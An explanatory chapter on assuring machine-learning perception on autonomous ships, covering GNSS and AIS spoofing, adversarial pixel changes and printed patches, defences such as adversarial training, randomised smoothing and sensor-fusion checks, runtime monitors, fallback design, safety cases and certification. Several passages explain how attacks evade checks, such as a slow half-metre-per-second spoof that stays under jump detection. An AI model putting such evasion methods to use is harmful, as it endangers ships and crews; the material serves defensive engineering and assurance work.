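The false sensor readings on Qantas flight 72 were accidental, but an attacker can produce false readings deliberately with a radio transmitter or a printed patch, without tampering with the ship's network or its weights. The network then processes the false readings correctly, but its output does not fit the ship's real surroundings.

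### False positions and false ships

A satellite positioning (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates its position using the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by about 300 metres. The signals are so weak when they arrive that a nearby transmitter can drown them out with noise, which is called jamming. A jammed receiver normally reports that it has lost its position. A spoofing transmitter imitates the satellite signals with timings that match a different place, so the receiver reports that place and may give no warning.

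AIS messages are easier to fake because they carry no digital signature. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast the position of a tanker that does not exist. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) counts this among the simplest attacks to develop and test. A ship can also broadcast a false position unintentionally, because AIS takes the position from the ship's GNSS receiver, which may be wrong.

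GPS spoofing and interference are both widespread. Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 ships and found 22 hot spots of GPS spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a blog post by RNTF, which advocates for more resilient navigation. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes interference far from any war zone that affected seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

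By comparing AIS with radar, a program can often tell whether the ship's own position or another ship's is false. AIS gives other ships' coordinates, so the program has to subtract the ship's GNSS position to find where they are relative to it. Radar measures their relative positions directly. If the ship's own position is 900 metres off, every AIS contact appears 900 metres from its radar echo, in the same direction. If only one contact is out of place, its AIS position is probably false. The method needs several ships or charted landmarks within radar range, so it works worst in the open ocean.

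### A collision during GPS interference

Early on 17 June 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided about 24 nautical miles off the United Arab Emirates, and both caught fire. The country's energy ministry said preliminary information suggested a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships (Gulf News, *Ship collision off coast due to navigational misjudgment*, 2025). UKMTO, a British centre that collects incident reports from merchant ships, saw no indication of hostile activity (Shipping Australia, 2025). Front Eagle's owner also called the collision a navigational incident and announced a full investigation. No final report appears to be public.

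Investigators have therefore not established that satellite interference contributed to the collision. There is good evidence of interference in the area, since Lloyd's List reported that UKMTO had warned ships about it the day before. The suspicion that it played a part comes mainly from companies and trade media. *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, by the tracking company Windward, connects the accident with persistent jamming earlier in the tanker's voyage.

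Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that Front Eagle turned sharply right just before the impact and that AIS plots show the ships turning towards each other. But the AIS plots are poor evidence here, because their positions come from the same receivers that the interference may have disturbed. Interference alone would also not explain why neither crew avoided the other ship, since radar and lookouts work without GPS.

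### Images made to mislead a detector

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice may still fool a network, because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs whose weights are all either 0.1 or −0.1. If random noise raises or lowers each input by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out and the unit's sum typically shifts by about 0.03. If an attacker instead raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers the others by the same amount, all the changes push the sum in the same direction and it shifts by 1.

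Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to find such changes. It repeats the one-step method from Bureau Veritas's sample report many times and cuts any change larger than the limit ε back to ε. PGD requires the network's weights, but an attacker without them can try many altered images and keep those that move the network's answer in the desired direction.

Both methods require access to the camera feed. An adversarial patch does not, because it can be a printed sheet fixed to a hull. It changes only a small area of the image, but can change that area by any amount. The attacker optimises the patch over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it works in most of them. A patch can make a detector report an object that is not there or overlook a real one, and for a ship, overlooking a boat is usually worse.

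#### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training procedure. For each image x with label y, the program searches for the change δ that increases the loss L most, then adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise over w the average of max L(w, x + δ, y), with every pixel change at most ε

Each training step includes an attack, so training takes several times as long. The trained network has no guarantee of withstanding every allowed change, because the search may miss the worst one and a better attack may find it. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against a standard collection of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. An ordinary network scores close to zero under those attacks. The test did not cover patches, which exceed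 the 8-level limit.

#### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, the noise method already suggested against backdoors, does come with a guarantee. The program takes the network's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most frequent answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no attacker can change the result with an alteration smaller than

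R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.16, R is about 0.5. The program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and a tight estimate can take thousands of copies per image.

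Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a smoothed classifier could be both correct and certified at R = 0.5 on 71% of the ImageNet test pictures. That is a strong result for large photographs, but R = 0.5 permits only a tiny alteration. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, it changes each value by about a third of one brightness level. Changing every colour value in a 20 by 20 pixel patch by half the brightness range gives an alteration of size about 17, roughly 35 times the limit.

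These defences complement the proofs about small input changes, which usually cover a single recorded image. Neither helps against a false AIS message, because the message is a normal input.

### Comparing camera, radar and AIS

Walter and colleagues, at the University of Plymouth, tried a defence that works outside the network. An attacker who fools one sensor usually leaves the others unaffected, so their Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) system checks whether the sensors agree. They recorded the camera picture and the radar, chart and AIS displays of the uncrewed vessel Bauza off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024. Three small detectors search the recordings for contacts, one for each kind of input. A program then makes three checks on every contact:

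- Multisensor validation looks for the same contact on the other sensors. A ship that AIS places within radar range should have a radar echo.
- Position validation converts the radar position into a place in the camera image and checks whether the camera's box is near it. The conversion multiplies the position by a 3 × 3 matrix, and the program allows for errors with a bell curve around the expected place.
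- Metadata validation compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. This can reveal a false tanker that an attacker has placed over a real buoy.

Each check raises or lowers the contact's confidence score by a fixed amount. If C₀ is the detector's own score, δₖ is the amount for check k, and sₖ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, the new score is

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃

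and the program cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With every δ at 0.2, a contact with a score of 0.6 rises to 1 if it passes all three checks and falls to 0 if it fails them all. The system shows the score to a remote operator and does not delete the contact.

#### What the loss figures measure

In this study, loss is the gap between a contact's confidence score and its true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. The main measure is the average of the squared gaps, so a false contact with a score of 0.7 adds 0.49 to the total before averaging. The loss does not measure how often an attack succeeds or how often a ship would collide.

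The table compares the detectors alone with the DFCR system. The baselines also included adversarial training on 197 patches and two ways of cleaning an image, JPEG compression and added noise.

| Test | Loss, detectors alone | Loss with DFCR | Reduction | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, real contacts | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | None tested |
| Altered pixels creating false AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | JPEG compression, 61% |
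| Patch creating a false camera contact | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | Adversarial training, 22% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | None tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | None tested |

The 35% reduction in loss lowers the typical score of a false contact only from about 0.71 to 0.57 (the square roots of the losses), and the detectors report anything above 0.3. JPEG compression worked much better in this test, but Walter and colleagues object that it can erase small distant boats and that attackers can design changes to survive it. Their attack could change pixels by up to 50 of 255 levels, far more than the 2 levels in the claim for a vessel detector.

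The 100% reduction for patches shows a strength of comparing sensors, because the patch fooled only the camera detector and neither radar nor AIS showed anything there. The 100% reduction for spoofing holds only for a single false contact. With three or five, the system still gave most of them high scores, perhaps because false AIS and radar contacts sometimes happened to confirm each other.

All these attacks were attempts to create false objects. Walter and colleagues suggest that their method could also help against patches that hide a boat, but they did not test this. Lowering the score of unconfirmed contacts might even make the system more likely to miss a wooden boat with no AIS and a weak radar echo. In the test without attacks, the DFCR scores spread over a range of 0.77, so at least one real contact must have scored 0.23 or less, which is below the normal reporting threshold. A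 collision avoidance system should therefore keep steering clear of an unconfirmed contact and use the low score only to alert the operator.

The figures come from attacks on scenes recorded during real trips on one stretch of water. They do not measure how a ship would behave if it acted on the scores during an attack.

#### Coordinated attacks that remain

The method assumes that radar is very hard to deceive. An attacker who broadcasts the AIS identity of a small ship and puts a real object of similar size in the right place can pass all three checks. Walter and colleagues consider this possible but of little practical use, because faking a ship where there is already a large object takes a lot of effort. A criminal who wants to make an unmanned ship stop or change course might find the effort worthwhile.

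An attacker could also flood the system with contacts until the computer can no longer keep up, but the study did not test this. In normal use, the unoptimised system took 0.28 seconds per image, which is fast enough for a detector that processes one image per second. The detectors alone took 0.10 seconds.

Jamming could also defeat the comparison. If nearby ships lose their GNSS positions, the system can no longer use their AIS messages to confirm that they are real. The program should distinguish between a sensor that detects no ship and one that is not working. Otherwise, jamming would lower the scores of real contacts just when the ship has less information than usual.

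### Monitoring the network while it runs

The DFCR system is one kind of runtime monitor. Bureau Veritas recommends automatic safeguards for seven situations, including missing or poor input data, use outside the intended conditions, unexpected behaviour, and runtime scores outside agreed limits. For each one, the deployer should define how the system detects the situation, how it responds, and which operators it notifies.

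#### Checking the inputs

The simplest monitors use physical limits. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah on 10 May 2025 after its AIS position had made large jumps, once to a point some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The trade news site gCaptain reported that a tracking company attributed stray positions to likely GNSS interference, but this is an analyst's interpretation, not an accident investigator's finding. Whatever caused the grounding, a program could have rejected those positions because a ship doing 20 knots covers only about 100 metres in ten seconds and cannot sail over land.

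A careful attacker avoids sudden jumps in the reported position. If a spoofer shifts it by half a metre per second, each ten-second step adds only 5 metres, which looks like an ordinary error, but after half an hour the position is 900 metres off. Calculating the position from the compass and the speed through the water can't reliably distinguish spoofing from an unmeasured current, because a current of one knot would produce almost the same difference. Radar distances to charted landmarks would reveal the false position. The echo sounder might also reveal it, if the water depth differs enough between the real and the false track.

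#### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

IMO's MASS Code says an autonomous system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its operational design domain (ODD). Instruments can measure some conditions directly, such as wind speed. For visibility, a program can check how far away the camera still detects ships that radar is tracking. If the camera stops detecting large ships at 2 nautical miles, there may be fog, or salt on the lens.

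Other monitors look inside the network. The developer records the activations r of one layer on the training images and calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new image, the monitor calculates

D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

With only one activation, D is the number of standard deviations between that activation and its average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 18 gives D = 4. The developer sets the alarm threshold using ordinary images that the network did not train on.

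This can detect changes that affect the whole image, such as heavy rain. It is less suited to detecting an unfamiliar boat, because a boat 16 pixels wide and 10 high fills less than 0.01% of a NavEYE image and hardly affects the activations for the whole image. Checking small parts of the image separately would help, but waves and foam would cause more false alarms.

#### Limiting the outputs

An output monitor blocks dangerous commands, regardless of why the network produced them. For the berthing network, it could enforce the rule from the verification example, which forbids increasing forward thrust when the ship is close to the quay and approaching too fast. This doesn't require a proof that the network obeys the rule, but the measured distance and speed must be correct.

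A detector's outputs must also be physically possible. A boat that was 600 metres away a second ago cannot have vanished. If its bounding box disappears, the monitor should keep the boat on the chart at its predicted position and look for it on radar. This helps when an adversarial patch starts to work at close range, but not if the detector never found the boat.

### Does a confidence threshold catch wrong answers?

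A Bureau Veritas note includes a sample log in which the network must respond within 1.5 seconds, with an error rate of at most 0.08 and a confidence of at least 80% for each output. The note also lists confidence thresholds among the measures against misleading outputs, but it defines a hallucination as false content that a model often presents with high confidence. A threshold cannot catch false outputs that have high confidence.

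Many detectors calculate their confidence score from a raw score z as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so z = 2 gives 88%, but this percentage is not a measured probability. If an unusual scene makes all the values entering the last layer three times as large, z can rise to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%, although the network has learned nothing about such scenes. Developers can use test images to correct the scores so that detections with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the test images.

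The results from Plymouth allow a rough test of the 80% limit. For the detectors alone, the median gap between score and truth translates into these median scores:

| Contacts | Median confidence | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.70 | No |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.74 | No |
| Three false contacts | 0.84 | Yes |
| Five false contacts | 0.83 | Yes |

With this threshold, the system would have rejected more than half of the real contacts and accepted more than half of the false ones in the last two tests. A developer would choose a different threshold for these detectors, but no threshold can separate real contacts from false ones well if the false ones tend to score higher.

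When the detector misses a boat, it draws no box around it, so there is no confidence score to compare with the limit. The error rate can't be measured directly either, because nobody on board knows the correct answer for each image. The program can estimate it by comparing the detector's output with radar and AIS, but the estimate is only as accurate as those sensors.

The invented sample log and event report illustrate, perhaps unintentionally, that a system can give a false output while its scores are within their limits. For the hour from 10:00, all the scores in the log meet their limits, and the lowest confidence is 81%. But the event report describes a false collision warning at 10:02, attributed to radar noise in bad weather. Bureau Veritas also lets deployers specify factors that justify exceeding the limits, such as heavily blurred images. Blurred images are a reason for a ship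 to slow down, so the approving authority should be wary of such exceptions.

A confidence threshold is still useful as an extra alarm that takes little compute, since a sudden drop in confidence often means something has changed. But it should not be the only evidence that the detector works.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of the 1,440 one-minute windows in a day produces about 14 false alarms a day. If the ship stops for ten minutes each time, it loses almost two and a half hours of sailing a day, and other ships have to avoid it when it stops in a channel. If the monitor only alerts the operator, and a real emergency occurs once a month, the operator will see more than 400 false alarms for each real one.

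The developer could require two alarms in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, the rate of false alarms would fall to 1,440 × 0.01² ≈ 0.14 a day, or about one a week. But glare on the water can last for many minutes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second window also takes another minute, during which a ship and a boat closing at 10 metres per second come 600 metres nearer.

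The response should match the strength of the evidence. After a single weak alarm, a ship can slow down slightly and point a second camera at the area. Disagreement between several sensors can trigger a stronger response. The monitor's limits should also depend on the distance to the nearest danger, since a ship with 10 miles of clear water has time to wait for a second alarm.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

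*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes Simplex, a way to use a complicated controller without having to trust it. The complicated controller, here a neural network, steers in normal operation. A simpler controller steers less efficiently but is easy to analyse. A switch monitors the ship's state and hands control to the simpler controller before the ship reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

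The switch only has to check whether the simple controller could still rescue the ship if the network's next command were wrong, not whether the network is right. Engineers calculate the set of positions and speeds from which a rescue is possible, and the switch hands control to the simple controller before the ship leaves that set. Calculating this set is easier than proving the network correct, because it involves only the simple controller and the ship's motion.

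Suppose that a ship and an obstacle approach each other at 10 metres per second. The monitor needs 20 seconds to detect a problem, and the simple controller needs 120 seconds to get the ship clear. The required distance is

10 × (20 + 120) = 1,400 metres

Detecting a failure takes 200 metres, and the manoeuvre takes another 1,200. If the network fails when the obstacle is 1,300 metres away, the switch happens at 1,100 metres, which is 100 metres too late. A cautious design therefore hands over control at least 1,400 metres from the obstacle, unless the network has already started a safe manoeuvre.

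| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1,400 m |
| Position of the obstacle uncertain by 100 m | 1,500 m |
| Monitor waits for one more one-minute window | 2,000 m |
| Closing speed reduced to 7 m/s | 980 m |

The vessel detector in the earlier example only has to detect small boats by the time they are 1,100 metres away. If detection and manoeuvre take 140 seconds, the closing speed must stay below about 7.9 metres per second. The builder has to install a better camera or slow the ship down, because switching software cannot respond to an obstacle that nobody has detected.

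On a ship, the simple controller could be an ordinary planner like the one by Patil and colleagues, using radar instead of the camera. Its developers would still have to show that it obeys the collision regulations in traffic, which is much harder than holding a speed or a distance. The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it did so as soon as the ship was back inside the limit, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and give contradictory rudder commands. Requiring a wider safety margin before switching back prevents this.

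A remote operator can be the backup instead, but needs time to understand the situation. If that takes a minute, the required distance grows by 600 metres. Under IMO's code, a person should have "ample time and sufficient information" before taking over, and the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

### When the fallback uses the same false data

A ship can switch to the simple controller without entering a fallback state. Under the MASS Code, a ship that loses its camera in fog and can safely continue on radar is in a degraded state. If radar fails too, and the ship can no longer stay within its approved limits, it enters a fallback state. If the fallback state fails, the crew or remote operators activate a contingency plan.

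Under the code, developers should define and test each fallback response in advance. The response should not create an intolerable risk, and the ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. If the risks are high enough, the ship should always have at least two independent fallback states. False data can make some fallback states dangerous.

| Fallback response | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
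|---|---|---|
| Slow down and alert the operator | Engine control and a data link | The operator sees the same false position on the chart |
| Stop the engines | Engine control | A current of one knot carries the ship almost 2 km in an hour |
| Hold position with thrusters | An accurate position | The ship follows a slowly drifting GNSS signal |
| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed | A false position hides a cable or pipeline |
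| Steer for open water by radar | Radar, compass and a chart | Radar misses a wooden boat |

Holding position is the most deceptive of these options because it sounds like the safest. If a spoofer moves the reported position east at half a metre per second, the control system registers an eastward drift and pushes the ship west, while all the displays show it holding still.

False sensor data can also defeat the Simplex switch. Suppose a reef is 1,100 metres ahead, but the false GNSS position puts it at 2,000 metres. The network continues because it has the wrong distance, the switch does not trigger because 2,000 metres is above its 1,400-metre threshold, and the simple controller would plan its turn from the wrong place. All three programs fail together because they rely on one antenna. A second GPS receiver hardly helps, because the same transmitter can deceive both.

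Under IMO's code, measures against foreseeable events that affect several systems at once should consist mainly of independent layers. The code is more specific about other equipment than about navigation. An independent function or a person must be able to supervise the stability control system continuously, and fire detection needs an independent means of confirmation. The navigation chapter requires an independent override and an alternative way to operate the ship if the navigation system fails. It does not require an independent check on the system's picture of its surroundings, and a system with a false GNSS position shows no obvious sign of failure.

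The developer can make that check by tracing every monitor, controller and fallback response to the sensors it uses. For a coastal ship, the switch might compare the GNSS position with radar distances to two charted landmarks and with the measured depth. If these differ by more than a set limit, the ship should stop using GNSS for that decision, tell the operator which sensors disagree, and choose a fallback response that does not need GNSS. A simulator test can then inject the slow drift of half a metre per second and measure how far the ship strays before the switch acts. If the ship strays beyond the clear water beside its route, the developer has to tighten the limit or restrict the ODD to waters with more room.

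## Judging the evidence and approving changes

By the time a vessel detector is ready for service, its developer has label audits, test results, proofs, backdoor scans and reports from sea trials. The flag state's maritime authority, or a classification society acting for it, has to decide whether this evidence is enough. A safety case makes that decision easier to check by stating what each piece of evidence supports and the assumptions it rests on.

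### A short safety case for one detector

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build such a case for a learned component. In the first two stages, the developer works out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, then turns this into requirements for the network. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and installation. At the end of each stage, the developer uses a template to write a section of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 items of evidence. AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and error, which a developer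 might use for steering.

For the coastal cargo ship, the top claim could be that the detector finds at least 99% of small boats ahead before they are within 1,100 metres, throughout its ODD, which covers only daylight. The results in this table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the training images are intact, correctly labelled and varied enough | Hashes match; two label errors in 630 boats; at least 200 boats in each combination of conditions; every image traceable | Boats on future voyages resemble the recorded ones |
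| Model: the network finds boats in time and has no known backdoor | One late detection in 473 unseen encounters; no alarm from the backdoor scan | The encounters are a fair sample of the route's traffic |
| Hardware: the ship runs the approved weights | Signed file; alarm within 10 seconds in every fault-injection test | No attacker controls the operating system |
| Operation: the ship responds safely when it leaves its ODD | Alert within 5 seconds in simulator and sea trials | The monitor recognises the limits of the ODD |

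The top claim also assumes that finding 99% of boats by 1,100 metres is enough. Hawkins and colleagues state this kind of assumption at the top of their template and leave its justification to the safety case for the whole system. An approver who reads only the detector's case could therefore accept a detector that meets its requirement even though the requirement itself is wrong.

The assumption about operation is probably the most likely to be false. A ship that leaves port three hours late in December may arrive after sunset. Because daylight fades gradually, "daylight" must be defined by a brightness limit that a sensor can measure. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the claim still applies twenty minutes after sunset. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that hands control back to its driver when the light fades, but an unmanned ship has no driver, and a remote operator would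 see the same dark picture. The safety case must therefore include evidence that the ship can slow down and continue safely on radar.

### Objections to safety cases

DNV's *AssuranceOps* compares building an assurance case to a lawyer presenting a case in court. The comparison also illustrates a common objection to assurance cases, that they encourage confirmation bias. A lawyer looks for evidence that helps the client, and an engineer who has to argue that a detector is safe may do the same. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

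Defenders reply that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Under AMLAS, a separate team also collects test data meant to make the network fail, and the developers don't get to see those data. This reduces bias in testing, but the team writing the argument can still leave out an inconvenient hazard. The approver should ask a second team to argue that the ship is unsafe and require the developer to submit failed tests as well as successful ones.

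Another objection is that a safety case can sound convincing without any indication of how confident anyone should be. If each of the four sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, and with ten such claims it could be as low as 50%. A bare list of passed tests has the same uncertainty but leaves it unstated. Calculating an overall figure would not solve the problem, because nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on a supplier's honesty. It is better to give numbers where tests support them and to list the remaining assumptions separately.

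Safety cases also go out of date. DNV acknowledges that developers often write them late, update them by hand and end up with a document that no longer matches the system. It proposes linking the case to the software used for training and installing networks, so that a new dataset, a new version or a reported problem triggers a review of the claims it affects.

Users of DNV's recommended practice RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), describe the system and its stakeholders' concerns, plan how to support the claims made about it, gather the evidence, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They repeat these steps as the system changes. In a position paper announced in March, DNV (2026) argues that one-time assurance is insufficient because models, data and operating conditions change. DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits if customers need them continuously,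 but the argument is sound for a network that engineers retrain. DNV's article doesn't report how many problems the method catches.

### From design to certificate

The MASS Code sets out five approval steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant submits a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do and within what limits, and a high-level risk assessment.
2. The authority reviews the preliminary design and approves a test plan. The plan should cover unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states.
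3. The applicant carries out the tests. Simulation can be part of them but should not replace full-scale testing.
4. For final approval, the applicant links the results to the plan and proposes what surveyors should inspect in service.
5. The ship operates under any conditions set during approval.

Full-scale tests require a ship at sea, so the authority can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area once the individual systems have passed their tests. After the ship passes its initial survey, it receives a MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record lists the ship's operating limits, fallback states and permitted deviations from other rules. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

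Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys follow the schedule of the ship's other safety certificates. The certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey or moves the ship to another flag. The code does not require surveyors to measure the detection rate again, but the authority can ask for this at the fourth step. For example, a surveyor could replay 300 stored encounters on the ship's own computer each year, which would reveal a wrong file or a faulty chip. The replay would not reveal a change in traffic, so the set also needs recent recordings.

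IMO plans to collect information during the experience-building phase, including operational data, data formats and stakeholders' access to the data, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). IMO does not have to complete this phase before adopting the binding code, so it could set the rules before much experience is available. Reports of cases where a detector missed a boat but no collision followed would be especially useful, because collisions are rare.

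Until then, each authority has to interpret the code for itself. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, written for IMarEST, a professional body of marine engineers, Liam Talbot warns that suppliers, operators, class societies and regulators could develop incompatible frameworks. He proposes a shared method that traces each requirement to the evidence for it and to the people who provide and accept that evidence.

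### What an approval in principle certifies

In November 2026, the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced that DNV had granted approval in principle to AUTONOMAST, its kit for converting crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports that the assessment covered autonomous navigation, remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault handling. The approval confirms that the design is feasible and faces no significant technical barriers to implementation.

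It does not certify a particular vessel or permit every kind of mission. The company has installed the kit on vessels ranging from 15-metre boats to roll-on/roll-off ships. A large ship needs more distance to turn than a 15-metre boat, so a detector that finds obstacles early enough for the boat could find them too late for the ship. An authority still needs evidence from the actual ship, with its cameras, engines and route.

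Ozberk also mentions a 2024 figure of more than 10,000 hours of operation in the Singapore Straits, but does not give the number of failures. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in 10,000 hours, and the software and conditions stayed the same throughout, this would only support a dangerous failure rate below one in about 3,300 hours.

### Retraining with night images

Suppose the owner of the coastal ship wants it to sail after dark, and the developer retrains the detector with night images. The ship was not previously allowed to operate at night, so its operational context changes and it needs a new approval under the Bureau Veritas note. Bureau Veritas includes a sample maintenance report for a similar update, which improves the detection of small vessels at night and in moderate fog, but the system in its examples was already allowed to operate at night. Even if the operational context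 stays the same, every update should go through all stages of the life cycle, from data checks to validation.

The MASS Code also calls for a review of the concept of operations after any software change. If the concept changes, the applicant should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and a surveyor should check that the ship still complies.

The code is less clear about retraining for the same conditions. Its examples of changes that need an additional survey include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A supplier could argue that a new weights file in the same format affects none of these, even if the detector now misses different boats. The code's table of documents to resubmit after a change also omits test reports, though the authority can still request them. Before issuing the first certificate, the authority should agree that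 any new weights count as a major modification.

| Evidence | After retraining | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the program code | Survives if the code is unchanged | Confirm that it is the same version |
| Checks of the old images and labels | Survive for those images | Check the new images and sign a new list for the full set |
| Detection rate by day | Lapses | Test again on unseen day encounters |
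| Detection rate by night | Did not exist | Test on unseen night encounters and at sea |
| Proofs about small image changes | Lapse | Prove them for the new weights |
| Backdoor scan | Lapses | Scan the final network |
| Comparison of original and shipboard versions | Lapses | Repeat, including night images |
| Signature on the weights | Valid only for the old file | Sign the new file and block the old one |
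| Activation limits, matrix checksums and monitor thresholds | Lapse if calculated from the old network | Recalculate and test |
| Tests of error-correcting memory and secure start-up | Survive if the hardware and settings are unchanged | Briefly test with the new file |
| Proofs about a separate berthing network | Survive if its inputs stay within the proven range | Confirm the range |

The old signature is easy to overlook because it stays valid, so the ship's computer may accept the old weights at night. Clarke and colleagues found that clean images can strengthen a weak backdoor, so the backdoor scan must cover the final network.

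An average score could hide the fact that a new network performs worse by day. Suppose the old network missed 1% of boats by day and 40% by night, and the new one misses 3% and 5%. With equal numbers of day and night encounters, the average miss rate falls from 20.5% to 4%, although the ship is now three times as likely to miss a boat by day. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing versions and repeating earlier tests after each change. For a ship, the comparison has to cover each set of conditions separately.

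Collecting the new data may take the longest. If the original plan covered three light conditions, three wave conditions and five types of boat, it had 45 combinations and needed 200 boats for each, or 9,000 in total. Adding moonlit and dark nights creates 30 more combinations, which require another 6,000 boats. Many of these boats will appear only as lights, so the developer also needs a new rule for drawing boxes around hulls that aren't visible.

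*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register for tracking when evidence stops being valid. Each entry lists the configuration and conditions the evidence applies to, a review date, and the changes that would invalidate it. Depending on the change, the evidence may remain valid, need a person's review, or require a new test. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) automates part of this assessment for software with many variants.

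A small update may need only local checks if the component keeps its agreed interface, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). For a detector, that interface must specify the distance at which it detects boats as well as the format of its bounding boxes. Otherwise, the planner could receive correctly formatted boxes too late to turn.

### Who can judge when the supplier holds the data?

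Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical networks, ranging from separate test data to a separate team or organisation. Bureau Veritas warns that a data provider who also helps evaluate the model might select favourable data, and suggests a review by an independent team. It also reserves the right to reject a developer's acceptance criteria, though strict criteria are of little use if the supplier chooses the test images.

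A classification society is more independent than the supplier's own staff, although the shipyard or owner normally pays its fees. A supplier's statement that it followed RP-0671 does not show that anyone independent assessed the work, since DNV offers the practice to any organisation, including the developer.

The assessor can test the detector without access to the training data. The assessor can use the ship's type of camera to record encounters, keep the recordings secret, and run the supplier's network on them. If the detector misses none, the 99% claim requires 299 suitable encounters. Collecting them takes about a month at ten a day.

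The assessor also has to count failed attempts. A network that misses exactly 1% of boats has about a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the supplier submits ten such networks and each gets a fresh set of encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the assessor reuses the same encounters, the supplier can also learn from the results. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) makes the general point that statistical validity is a property of the experiment, not of the number it produced. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, and the assessor should replace the test set after a failure.

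Secret tests cannot show where the training images came from or whether someone planted a backdoor. To check this, the assessor needs access to the data, which the supplier may consider a trade secret. One compromise is for the assessor to inspect the data on the supplier's premises. The supplier hands over a signed list of hashes for all its images before the assessor chooses a random sample to inspect. The supplier then cannot swap those images for better ones without changing the hashes. It could still leave bad images off the list, so the assessor should also watch a training run that uses only the listed files and check that it reproduces the submitted weights.

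If the supplier refuses, the authority should treat the claims about data as unsupported, however good the test results are. It can reject the system or restrict it to uses in which failing to detect a boat cannot by itself lead to a collision, such as assisting a human lookout who remains responsible for the watch.
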